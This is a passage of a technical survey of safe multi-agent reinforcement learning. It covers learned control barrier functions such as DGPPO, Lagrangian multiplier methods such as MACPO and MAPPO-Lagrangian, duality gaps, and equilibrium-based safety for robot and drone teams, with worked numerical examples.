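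- in dangerous states: max(0, γ + h)
- in states with h ≥ 0: max(0, γ − ḣ − λ·h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ = 0.01 is a margin. The third term is the barrier condition in continuous time. Each term rules out a useless barrier that would satisfy the other two. Without the first term, the network could output −1 everywhere, and without the second, it could output +1 everywhere. Without the third, it could output the distance to the nearest neighbour minus the minimum distance, which ignores speed.

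Only the third term depends on the policy. Training estimates ḣ from the values of h at two successive moments, so the estimate includes the neighbours' movements. The policy is then corrected through a differentiable model of the agents' motion. Another term, with weight 0.1, keeps each action close to that of a standard goal-reaching controller. The method therefore needs known dynamics and a controller that can already do everything in the task except avoid collisions.

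Qin and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound, which limits the probability that a new run breaks the three conditions but does not rule it out. The bound assumes that every training run satisfies the conditions with the margin, and that new runs come from the same distribution. The second assumption may not hold, because a trained controller produces its own runs and these can differ from the training data. Qin and colleagues therefore collect fresh data after each update and argue that the difference becomes negligible once training settles, but they leave the analysis of this process to future work.

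In one test, Qin and colleagues trained eight drones and then flew up to 1,024 in a simulated maze. With 1,024 drones, the average drone was safe 97.41% of the time. An extra step that corrects actions whenever they break the learned condition raised this to 99.56%. At any given moment, about 27 drones were still too close to something without the correction, and four or five with it. They explain that the conditions can fail in new states even if they hold on all the training data. Garg and colleagues accordingly say that learned barriers guarantee safety in theory but not in practice.

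### The worst future violation as a barrier

DGPPO, an extension of MAPPO, needs neither a model nor a ready-made controller. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, start from a constraint c that is easy to write down. For collisions between agents of radius r, it is

c = 2r − (distance to the nearest neighbour)

The sign is the reverse of the usual one, so c is positive when two agents overlap. The barrier is the largest value that c will reach from now on if every agent follows its current policy:

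V(now) = max of c over the present and all future steps

In the invented run below, 2r is 0.10 and the run ends after the fifth step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| c | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| V | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

With the reversed sign, the barrier condition is V(next) ≤ (1 − λ)·V(now), and Zhang and colleagues use λ = 0.3. The constraint c would fail this test at the first step, because it may rise only to −0.21 and in fact rises to −0.15. Yet the agents never touch. V passes at every step, and the proof shows that this always happens when the current policy is safe:

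1. The worst value from now on is the larger of c(now) and V(next), so V(next) ≤ V(now).
2. If V(now) ≤ 0, then V(now) ≤ (1 − λ)·V(now), because multiplying a negative number by a fraction brings it closer to zero. Hence V(next) ≤ (1 − λ)·V(now).

V is therefore a valid barrier, and it automatically respects the motors' limits because the policy can only take actions that the motors allow. The look-ahead barrier for cars uses the same idea, with full braking as the fixed policy. DGPPO uses the policy that the team is currently learning, and estimates the outcome with a network instead of simulating it at every step.

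The proof requires a policy without randomness, but the team has to act randomly to explore. DGPPO therefore collects two sets of runs for each update. In one set, the agents sample their actions, and the algorithm uses these runs to improve the policy and estimate the cost of the task. In the other set, each agent takes its most probable action, and the network learns V from these runs.

### Neighbours that come and go

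In four of the test tasks, an agent can sense others only within a radius of 0.5, so its number of neighbours changes during a run. A graph neural network handles this by treating agents, goals and detected obstacle points as nodes. Each node within range sends the agent a message containing its relative position and velocity. The network takes a weighted sum of the messages, so it works with any number of neighbours in any order.

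A new neighbour can still trigger a false violation when it enters the sensing radius. Suppose V jumps from −0.20 to −0.10 because another agent has just come into view. The condition allows V to rise only to −0.14, so the algorithm would register a violation although no agent did anything dangerous. Graph barrier functions avoid this if the network gives zero weight to neighbours near the edge of the sensing range, so that their arrival doesn't change V.

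Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if the weight is zero beyond a distance of R − 2d, where R is the sensing radius and d is the furthest an agent can travel in one step. In their tasks, the speed limit is 10 units per second and each step lasts 0.03 s, so 2d is 0.6 at top speed. That is more than the sensing radius, so the weight would have to be zero for every neighbour. An agent that starts from rest cannot come close to that speed within a run, which makes the requirement easier to meet. However, the network has to learn these zero weights, and nothing enforces them.

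A second theorem extends the barrier to larger teams. If the barrier satisfies the condition for as many agents as fit into a disc of radius 2R + 2d, it satisfies the condition for any number of agents. With the sizes used in these tasks, several hundred agents fit into that disc, far more than the three to eight used in training. The theorem also requires that each agent's motion depend only on its own actions, which excludes tasks in which agents push the same box. Both results also assume that an agent's own observations determine V, which fails if two situations look the same to the agent but end differently.

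### One safe and one unsafe sample

For every action in the exploratory runs, DGPPO first computes the barrier violation:

C = max(0, V(next) − (1 − λ)·V(now))

If there are several constraints, it takes the largest violation. It then chooses the learning signal:

Ã = A if C = 0

Ã = ν·C if C > 0

A is the task advantage, the amount by which the total task cost was higher than expected, so a negative A is good. ν is a penalty weight. Training minimises the average of Ã·log π, where π is the probability of the action, with the usual PPO limit on the size of each policy change. This makes actions with a negative Ã more likely and those with a positive Ã less likely.

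Suppose V(now) is −0.10, so V(next) may be at most −0.07. Two actions each have a task advantage of −0.02, which means both helped the task.

- The first leads to V(next) = −0.08. The condition holds, C is zero and Ã is −0.02, so the action becomes more likely.
- The second leads to V(next) = −0.03. C is 0.04, and with ν = 1 the signal is +0.04. The action becomes less likely, although it helped the task and the predicted run is still free of collisions.

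No task advantage can outweigh a violation within the same sample. If every available action breaks the condition, they all receive a positive signal, but the worst action receives the largest, so probability moves towards the least dangerous one.

Zhang and colleagues show that the safety and task updates would not interfere if the policy had separate parameters for every state. The method would then be a form of the gradient projection used in the StarCraft battles that needs little computation. A real network shares its parameters between states, so an update for an unsafe state also changes behaviour in safe ones, which may be why ν still matters. It starts at 1 to encourage exploration and doubles after 50% and again after 75% of training.

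The signal also leaves out violations later in the run, which a reward penalty would include. When Zhang and colleagues added them in a box-pushing task, the task cost fell much more slowly, and the agents avoided whole regions where violations were likely instead of choosing safe actions there.

### Comparison with penalties and multipliers

The main comparison uses teams of three in seven tasks. In four, agents with laser range sensors reach assigned goals, spread out over goals, form a line, or reach goals while steering like bicycles. In two others, which use different simulators, the agents push a box or package from the inside. In the last, they turn a heavy bar to a target angle. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested every trained team from 32 starting positions. The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for the entire run, which is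 stricter than the share of time agents are safe, the measure Qin and colleagues report.

The fixed-penalty baselines add β·max(0, c) to the task cost. Zhang and colleagues also tested multipliers and a penalty weight that rises on a schedule.

| Method | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DGPPO | λ = 0.3; ν rises from 1 to 4 | Safety rate near 100% in every task, at the lowest cost of any method that safe |
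| Fixed penalty | Several values of β, including 0.02 and 0.1 | Either safe at a high task cost or good at the task but unsafe |
| Scheduled penalty | β starts at 0.01 and rises after 50% and 75% of training | Task cost climbs as β rises |
| Multiplier with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ | Two starting values | The same split as with fixed penalties |
| Multiplier with a learning rate of 0.1 | One setting | Large swings and spikes in both cost and safety |

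No single baseline setting worked for every task, because the same weight favoured safety in one and performance in another. Zhang and colleagues report that DGPPO, using one set of parameters throughout, matched the task performance of baselines that ignored safety and the safety rate of the most cautious ones. Results were similar in two further tasks, in which agents control the joints of simulated running robots behind a moving wall.

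The size of the penalties helps explain why the baselines differ. In the goal-reaching tasks, an agent one unit from its goal adds about 0.011 to the cost of each step, before averaging over the team. If two agents overlap completely, c is 0.10, and the penalty is 0.01 with β = 0.1 or 0.002 with β = 0.02. A brief collision can therefore add less to the total cost than a detour. A much larger β would prevent this, but could make agents too cautious, like the robots in the corridor. DGPPO avoids this trade-off within a sample because it ignores the task there once the barrier condition fails.

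Some of the baselines behave similarly despite their different names. With the learning rate of 10⁻⁷ taken from the official code, a multiplier hardly changes during training and acts almost like a fixed penalty. Only the version with a learning rate of 0.1 tests an adjustable weight. Only a few fixed weights were tried, so a better one may exist for each task, but finding it would require the separate tuning that DGPPO avoids.

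Even a perfect score would leave room for about 1% of unsafe agents, since each method has only 288 agent runs per task.

Zhang and colleagues trained larger teams of five and seven on the line task. DGPPO performed about as well as with three agents, while the scheduled penalty was mostly safe with five but not with seven. In another test, they trained eight agents to reach goals and then ran the same policy in larger teams:

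| Agents in the test | Safety rate | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1.67 |
| 16 | 99.2% | 1.78 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 1.75 |
| 128 | 98.2% | 1.84 |
| 512 | 98.5% | 1.82 |

The rate barely falls beyond 32 agents because the researchers kept the density of the crowd constant. They say that the policy cannot be used at much higher densities than in training. The 98.5% rate is also per agent, so in a team of 512, seven or eight agents become unsafe in an average run.

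### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of DGPPO at a time, usually in a single task. The choice of λ made little difference strictly between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the predicted worst case is not allowed to get worse, and the agents were safe but did the task poorly. At λ = 1.2, they became unsafe, as the formula predicts, because the condition allows V to rise from −0.10 to +0.02, which is a collision.

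A constant ν = 1 gave a lower safety rate, and constant values of 4 and 8 made the task cost fall more slowly. But with enough training, values from 1 to 6 all reached the same cost in the spreading task. Unlike the baselines' penalty weights, the weight ν therefore affected how fast the team learned the task but not its final performance.

Replacing the learned barrier with c lowered the safety rate in a box-pushing task by about 15%. Removing the barrier condition and penalising only actual violations lowered it further. Learning V from the randomised runs made both safety and task cost worse, so the second set of runs seems necessary.

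Two other variants show why DGPPO treats each sample separately. In one, the agents trained on the task only when the batch for that update contained no violations. This rarely happened with 16,384 samples per batch, so the agents learned to be safe but did the task badly. The other variant averaged V(next) − (1 − λ)·V(now) without first setting negative values to zero. A margin of −0.05 in one sample then cancels out a violation of 0.03 in another, and the policy became unsafe.

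DGPPO collects twice as much data per update as the baselines. To check whether this explained its advantage, Zhang and colleagues gave three baselines twice the data in the bar-turning task. The extra data did not help consistently. With β = 0.02, a larger batch improved performance, but longer training reduced it. DGPPO still performed better in both cases. It took about 12 hours to train, while the penalty methods took 10 and the multiplier methods took 14.

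### When the barrier describes a poor policy

The barrier predicts what happens under the current policy, which is bad early in training. In a hypothetical example, two robots of radius 0.05 drive straight at each other. Under their current policy they will overlap completely, so V is +0.10 in every state before the crash, but the condition requires V(next) ≤ 0.07.

If one robot waits for a step, the crash happens a little later and V stays at 0.10. Waiting therefore has the same violation as advancing, 0.03, even though it is the start of a sensible plan. The barrier doesn't reflect that plan because V is calculated as if the robot returns to its old policy at the next step. If the robot instead moves 0.04 to the side and then drives straight on, the overlap shrinks and V(next) is 0.06, which satisfies the condition, so learning can begin with this action. The bootstrapping problem of learned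 barriers is that a poor policy produces a barrier that reflects only improvements that still help when the old behaviour resumes.

In the ideal case, the barrier and the policy improve together. If V is exact and the new policy satisfies the old barrier's condition in every state that the old barrier marks as safe, the team never leaves those states, so the set of safe states cannot shrink from one update to the next. But the network only estimates V, training checks the condition only in the states that the team visits, and the estimate goes out of date when a teammate changes its policy.

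The network also needs examples of constraint violations, because it can learn positive values of V only from runs that contain them. This means agents have to collide before the barrier can detect danger. The second set of runs, in which the policy takes its most probable actions, adds further risk because a policy that still crashes will crash in these runs too. Zhang and colleagues report safety rates over the course of training, which are steadier than the baselines', but not the total number of collisions. The evidence therefore concerns deployment risk and convergence much more than risk during training.

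### Learning the barrier after the policy

Training the policy before the barrier can keep the policy from changing while the barrier is learned. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, first train a team with MAPPO and no safety constraint, then freeze its policy. A graph network then learns a barrier and a correction that the agents add to the frozen policy's action. An optimisation program provides examples of good corrections, and the loss again contains terms for safe states, unsafe states and the barrier condition. Because unsafe states are rare, the method stores safe and unsafe data separately and samples from both in a fixed ratio.

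The researchers tested it in a simulated task in which agents have to cover landmarks without colliding or leaving the area.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety constraint | 31.2% | 84.8% | −900 |
| MAPPO with a multiplier | 8.4% | 80.9% | −960 |
| MACPO, which limits each policy update | 2.3% | 72.7% | −1,019 |
| Frozen policy with a learned barrier | 3.3% | 82.9% | −938 |

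The learned correction removes about 90% of MAPPO's violations with little loss of coverage. This result does not support the abstract's claim of "zero-violation" safety. MACPO has a slightly lower violation rate than the learned correction. The paper defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks covered, but this definition does not match its figures.

The method does nothing to make the first stage safe. MAPPO learns by ordinary trial and error, and the resulting policy still has a violation rate of 31%. Freezing this policy gives the barrier a steadier target, but only after the riskiest part of training is over. Deng and colleagues add that a poor frozen policy may need constant correction and can get stuck in narrow passages.

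### Verification and real drones

A low loss means that a learned barrier satisfies its conditions in most of the sampled states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that penalising violations at samples does not by itself make a network a valid certificate, and that barriers learned as a policy's value function, as in DGPPO, are not verified. A graph barrier that meets all the conditions provably keeps any number of agents safe, but nobody has shown that a trained network meets them.

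*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) says that the main drawback of learned barriers is arguably the amount of computation needed to check a network after training. Its method replaces the exact conditions with simpler linear ones that imply them, which makes larger networks practical to check. But the check needs a model of the dynamics to bound the next state, and DGPPO is meant for systems without one. In the DGPPO paper, Zhang and colleagues write that it is hard to learn to satisfy the condition in every state, and that they have not considered dynamics with random disturbances.

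DGPPO has nevertheless worked outside simulation. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) used it for small drones that carry a shared load on cables. They trained one policy in a simplified two-dimensional simulation with three to five drones, varying the stiffness of the cables and adding noise to the measurements. The policy then flew real teams of up to six drones without further training. In some flights, other drone teams served as moving obstacles.

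A real drone moves continuously and follows its planned positions only approximately. Choi and colleagues therefore tighten each constraint by the largest effect a tracking error can have. If two drones may each be 2 cm away from their planned positions, the extra margin between them has to be 4 cm, because both errors can reduce the gap. Their theorem then guarantees safety between decisions as well, but it assumes that the policy satisfies the tightened constraints at every decision. The flights support this assumption but do not prove it. They also do not measure the risk of learning on real drones, since all the training took place in simulation.

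Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, object that learned barriers, including DGPPO's, generally lack formal guarantees. In their method, the network chooses only short-term destinations, and a hand-designed controller gets each agent there safely. The safety formula includes the braking distance and, as in the work of Cai and colleagues, assumes that both agents in a pair will brake. A policy trained with three agents and three obstacles kept almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 agents or 21 obstacles. Guo and colleagues also cite a result in which another method with hand-written barriers performed worse than DGPPO on the same tasks. Their guarantee requires a known model of each agent's motion and a constraint that someone can write down, so it does not cover the systems for which DGPPO learns its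 barrier.

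## Cost budgets with an adjustable penalty weight

An adjustable penalty weight, or multiplier, is meant to spare the designer from choosing a fixed one. The designer sets a limit on acceptable harm, and the algorithm raises the weight while the team exceeds that limit and lowers it otherwise. In the DGPPO experiments, no fixed weight suited every task, and multipliers did no better.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to teams of agents with two algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. It also introduced Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks for testing them. In these tasks, each agent moves some of the joints of one simulated robot, and together the agents have to make it run without hitting obstacles.

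### A limit on the average run

Both algorithms address a constrained decision process. At each step, the agents receive a reward and also a cost, a number that is zero or positive and measures harm. The team has to maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget:

expected value of (c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …) ≤ budget

Gu and colleagues give every agent its own cost and budget. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so its teammates can raise that cost only by changing later states. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at the time but disrupt traffic and cause a hazard later.

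*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, includes Ant tasks in which a four-legged robot runs along a corridor 10 m wide. Each step costs 1 if the robot is less than 1.8 m from a wall or has fallen over. The budget of 50 allows an average of 50 such steps per run. A team would also meet this budget if it had 500 such steps in every tenth run and none in the other nine.

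### How the multiplier moves

With a multiplier m, the agents maximise reward − m · (cost − budget). After each update of the policies, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts m:

new m = max(0, old m + step × (cost − budget))

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost is 30 and the step size is 0.005. The multiplier m then rises by 0.1 per update. If the team starts to behave safely only at m = 1.5, the break-even weight against an always-advancing partner in the corridor, m takes 15 updates to get there from zero. Until then, the team explores at three times the permitted cost.

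Now suppose the cost is 30 whenever m is below 1.5 and zero otherwise. At 1.5 the team becomes safe, so m falls by 0.05 to 1.45. The team becomes unsafe again, so m rises to 1.55, and two safe updates follow before the next unsafe one. The average cost is exactly 10, but the team exceeds the budget in every third update.

Policies also need time to respond to a new weight. The table adds a delay of ten updates between a change in m and the change in behaviour.

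| Step size | Delay | Unsafe updates before the first safe one | Highest multiplier | Repeating pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | none | 15 | 1.55 | 1 unsafe, 2 safe |
| 0.005 | 10 updates | 25 | 2.55 | 16 unsafe, 32 safe |
| 0.05 | 10 updates | 12 | 12 | 12 unsafe, 32 safe |

The delay causes overshoot, because the multiplier m keeps rising after it has passed the value the team needs. It then comes down slowly, at half the speed it rose, because the cost can exceed the budget by 20 but fall below it by only 10. A step size ten times as large halves the initial unsafe phase but pushes m to eight times the necessary value. Real policies change more gradually than this, and their swings are smoother.

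With a budget of zero, which a designer would naturally choose for collisions, the penalty weight can never fall. The cost is never negative, so cost − budget is at least zero, and every accident raises the weight permanently. Agents that explore at random will keep having occasional accidents, so the weight keeps growing until the safest behaviour is to do almost nothing.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

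MAPPO-Lagrangian applies the multiplier inside MAPPO. For every action, critics estimate a reward advantage, which is how much more reward than expected the action leads to, and a cost advantage, defined in the same way. Apart from a term that is the same for all actions, the learning signal is

reward advantage − m · cost advantage

Each agent has its own multiplier and takes a few gradient steps per update, five in the experiments.

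MACPO instead tries to satisfy the budget within each update. The agents update one at a time in random order:

1. An agent estimates how a change in its policy would affect the team's reward, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated.
2. It looks for the change that raises the reward most while its estimated cost stays within the budget and the new policy stays close to the old one. Closeness here means a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ.
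3. It tests the resulting step and shortens it if it breaks a limit.
4. If no permitted step meets the budget, the agent ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, which ignore costs, using five random seeds. Both safe methods brought the cost down to about zero, MACPO more steadily, while the other three kept violating the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the harder Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, but neither safe method ever earned more than HAPPO.

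Gu and colleagues plotted cost throughout training, so these experiments show the risk during training. Both safe methods started with unsafe policies and were above the cost limit early in training. Gu and colleagues attribute MAPPO-Lagrangian's less steady start to its five gradient steps, which may be too few to solve the constrained problem at that stage.

### What MACPO's guarantee assumes

According to the main theorem of Gu and colleagues, the reward never falls from one update to the next and every policy along the way meets every budget. The proof limits how much an agent's cost can change:

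new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν · (sum of all agents' KL divergences)

The estimated change depends only on the agent's own new policy. Its teammates' changes enter only through the last term, so each agent can plan its own update as long as all agents change their policies slowly. Agents that update early use part of the allowance, leaving less for those that update later.

The allowance is tiny because ν = 4γ · A / (1 − γ)², where A is the largest cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. Zhao and colleagues ran MACPO with a KL limit of 0.008, so a single agent that uses its whole limit adds at least 317 to the bound. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the last term below 10, the KL divergences of all the agents would have to total less than about 0.00025.

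Practical MACPO also differs from the theorem by limiting the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum, estimating all quantities from samples, and replacing the cost and reward with linear approximations. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) concludes that practical updates do not guarantee that the constraints hold on every trajectory. The theorem also assumes that the initial policy meets the budgets. An untrained team's policy usually does not, and in the experiments the teams started outside their limits, where the guarantee does not apply.

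MAPPO-Lagrangian has no such theorem. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee hard constraints, but that it is easy to implement and takes little computing time.

### A simpler update with a capped multiplier

MACPO has to work with second derivatives of the KL divergence, and the matrix that holds them grows with the square of the number of network parameters. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues replaced this calculation in a method called MAFOCOPS. They first solve the problem as if a policy could assign any probability to any action, which gives a simple formula:

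new probability ∝ old probability · exp( (reward advantage − m · cost advantage) / τ )

The temperature τ controls how strongly the policy reacts. The network then learns to imitate this ideal policy by ordinary gradient steps. Training skips sampled states where the new policy has moved too far from the old one.

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a risky or a safe action, and the risky action's reward and cost are both higher by 1. With τ = 2.2, the value Zhao and colleagues use in the MuJoCo tasks, the probability of the risky action rises to 61% if m = 0 and falls to 47% if m = 1.3.

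The value 1.3 is also the upper limit on m in their MuJoCo experiments. The cap prevents the runaway growth described above, but it also limits the weight given to safety. If a risky action brings more than 1.3 units of reward advantage per unit of cost advantage, the agents won't give it up, however much harm they have already caused.

Zhao and colleagues varied the cap on four tasks and divided each result by HAPPO's:

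| Highest multiplier | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Cost | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

A higher cap lowers the average reward without clearly reducing the average cost, as one would expect if the extra weight comes mostly from overshoot. However, the results differ greatly between tasks.

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues set the budgets at half the cost that ordinary algorithms incurred after a million samples, which gave 25, 30 and 50 for three kinds of robot. All three safe methods met the budgets after ten million samples, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. It also processed samples 24% faster than MACPO with two agents on Ant and 58% faster with eight. However, MAFOCOPS's worst-case bound on the cost still contains a sum over the agents, so the bound gets looser as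 the team grows.

MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a separate starting multiplier for each of four groups of MuJoCo tasks, from 0.38 to 0.59, while the other two methods used the same settings throughout. This conflicts with *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which says that updating the multiplier during training avoids sensitivity to its starting value. The step size probably explains the difference. In two further tasks with simulated robot hands, Zhao and colleagues set MAPPO-Lagrangian's step size to 10⁻⁷ and 9·10⁻⁷. A multiplier with such a small step size acts almost like a fixed weight, as in the DGPPO comparison, so its starting value matters a great deal.

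In one of the hand tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed above the budget for a long time, then dropped suddenly, along with much of its reward. This looks like the delay and overshoot in the worked example, although Zhao and colleagues do not show how the multiplier changed.

### New runs with a learned simulator

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) retested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian against a method called CA-MAMBA. CA-MAMBA learns a world model, a simulator built from the team's past experience that also predicts each agent's cost. The policies train mostly on simulated runs, but CA-MAMBA adjusts the multiplier using the cost of real runs because the simulator may underestimate harm.

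Fewer real interactions also give agents fewer chances to do real damage during training. Shmueli and Shperberg gave CA-MAMBA and two older methods the same number of real interactions. On robot tasks with a speed limit, all three finished within the limit, and CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times the reward of the other two. They also ran StarCraft battles in which lost units count as cost. No method met a limit of zero casualties. CA-MAMBA met 5 of 12 looser limits, and the better of the two older methods needed ten times as many interactions to match that.

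Shmueli and Shperberg also examined the multiplier on one task of each kind. They rescale reward and cost advantages to the same spread, so a multiplier of m = 1 gives both equal weight.

| Task | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tight speed limit | Adjusted in training | Rises too slowly and misses the limit |
| Tight speed limit | Adjusted with ten times the step size | Meets the limit with less reward |
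| Tight speed limit | Fixed at 1 | Meets the limit with as much reward as the slow multiplier |
| StarCraft battle | Fixed at 1 | Less than half the casualty cost of agents that ignore it, and more wins |
| StarCraft battle | Fixed at 5 | The agents avoid combat and win no battle |

In the speed-limit results, as in the worked example, a small step leaves the team unsafe for too long and a large one reduces reward. A fixed weight did better than either, but probably because rescaling the advantages gives the weight a natural unit. Without rescaling, the size of an advantage in a task's raw units doesn't help in choosing the weight.

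### Why no multiplier may be right for a team

Even with a perfectly adjusted multiplier, training may not find the best safe team policy. For each multiplier m ≥ 0, some policy maximises reward − m · (cost − budget). The lowest of these maxima is never below the best reward that the constraint permits. The difference is the duality gap. When the gap is zero, searching for a good multiplier amounts to solving the original problem.

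*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that the duality gap is zero for a single agent with a sufficiently general class of policies. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that this result does not extend to teams. The proof relies on a difference in how one agent and several agents can randomise.

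Suppose two robots hold the ends of a glass pane, and each either walks or stays. If both walk, the team earns a reward of 1, but the movement strains the glass, at a cost of 1. If only one walks, the cost is also 1 and the reward is zero. If both stay, reward and cost are zero. The cost budget is 0.5.

A central controller can toss one coin for both robots. Half the time both walk, and otherwise both stay, so the expected reward and the expected cost are both 0.5.

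Robots that decide independently cannot do this. If each walks with probability p, both walk with probability p², and at least one walks with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The budget caps the second probability at 0.5, so p can be at most 0.293, and the expected reward is then only 0.086. Giving the two robots different probabilities would lower the reward.

No multiplier m makes p = 0.293 the best response. For m below 1, the best response is for both robots to always walk, which uses twice the budget. For m above 1, it is for both to always stay. At m = 1, both plans have a value of 0.5, while the independent policy with p = 0.293 has a value of 0.086. The duality gap is therefore about 0.41, and updating the multiplier will keep switching the robots between exceeding the budget and always staying.

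Chen and colleagues show that a gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy requires such coordinated randomness. Without a constraint, a team always has an optimal policy with no randomness, which independent agents can carry out. A constrained problem with only one agent is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. No known algorithm is efficient in every case when a problem has both several agents and a constraint.

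The duality gap also limits what training can achieve. In Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem for multiplier methods, the bound on constraint violation contains a term that shrinks with more updates and a term, equal to twice the duality gap, that doesn't shrink. They also designed a method without multipliers, but a different gap limits it. In one of their examples, the multiplier method always produces policies that break the constraint while the method without multipliers finds the optimum, and in another the reverse happens.

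*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) nevertheless claims a zero gap for constrained teams. The proof needs a convex set of team policies, meaning that blending two permitted policies always gives another permitted one. The glass example shows that the method of blending matters. If each robot blends its own probabilities of walking and staying, the result is a valid team policy, but its costs are not the blend of the two policies' costs. They would be if both robots used a shared random draw to choose between the two policies, so the two results may rest on different assumptions about what the agents share.

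A team can sometimes create such a shared draw. The designer could load the same list of random numbers into both robots before they start, or the robots could react to something they both see, such as a clock. The MuJoCo agents control parts of one body, whose changing posture could serve as the shared signal, so the gap may be small there. But even perfect coordination would meet the budget only on average, and the glass would still be under full strain on half the occasions.

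### The epigraph form

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), by several of the researchers behind DGPPO, starts from the case of zero tolerated violations, where training with a multiplier becomes unstable. Its method, Def-MARL, replaces the adjustable weight with an adjustable target z for the task cost. Here the task cost measures how poorly the team does its job, and the constraint applies to the worst violation during a run, as in DGPPO. For a given z, the team minimises

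max( worst violation , task cost − z )

If the result is zero or negative, some policy is safe and meets the target. The algorithm searches for the smallest z that gives such a result.

A hypothetical choice between three team policies shows how this approach differs from a multiplier. If the worst violation is negative, the team always kept a margin.

| Policy | Task cost | Worst violation | Value at z = 7 | Value at z = 7.5 |
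|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 7.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow | 9 | −0.3 | 2 | 1.5 |

At z = 7 the smallest value is 0.2, so no safe policy meets the target. At z = 7.5 the medium policy reaches zero and is the best safe choice. Using a multiplier m would never select it, because minimising task cost + m · violation gives the fast policy for m below 10 and the slow one for m above 10.

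The epigraph form has no duality gap because it only restates the original problem. The safety limit doesn't depend on units, so measuring the violation in centimetres instead of metres changes the values in the table but not which of them are positive. Because the epigraph form takes the maximum of two terms, the update is computed from the violation alone whenever the violation is larger, and no multiplier has to grow first.

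Finding the best policy for a given z is as hard as before, though, and a network can still settle on a poor one. Training also has to cover a range of z values, because the right z depends on the situation. In Def-MARL, the policy receives z as an input, and each agent solves its part of the search for the smallest safe z while the team is operating. The researchers report the best overall performance and stable training across eight tasks in two simulators, and also tested the method on real quadcopters. As with DGPPO, the agents learn about violations by committing them, so the results are evidence about convergence and deployment risk.

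### A constraint in every state

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, also reject a limit on average cost and require the team to stay safe in every state it visits. Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy ignores the reward and tries to maximize the team's smallest future safety margin. The task policy pursues the reward, but may only take actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. In states where the safety policies cannot keep the team safe, the agents follow them instead of the task policies.

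As in MACPO, the agents update one after another. With ten agents and five actions each, the team compares 50 actions per state instead of nearly ten million combinations. Each agent accounts for its teammates' latest choices, so it cannot use up a safety margin they already depend on. Li and Azizan prove that the known safe region never shrinks and that the team converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own policy within the limits its teammates' policies leave it.

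An equilibrium may still be far from the best team policy. Suppose the two robots have to carry the glass past a pillar. Passing on the left takes 20 seconds and passing on the right takes 10, but if they choose different sides, the glass breaks. When both go left, neither can switch alone without breaking the glass, so "both left" is a generalised Nash equilibrium even though it takes twice as long as "both right".

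The safety policies can get stuck in the same way. If something blocks the left side and both robots currently go left, the pane also breaks if only one of them switches to the right. The method then classifies the state as unsafe, although the robots could pass on the right together. Li and Azizan acknowledge this limit and refer to the largest safe region that the method can identify. They accept it because comparing all combinations of actions would take too much computation.

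The proofs assume finite sets of states and actions, known dynamics and no randomness. For robots, Li and Azizan built an approximation called MADAC, which uses multipliers again. An agent with continuous actions cannot list the permitted ones, so each agent gets a multiplier that rises when its actions would leave the safe region.

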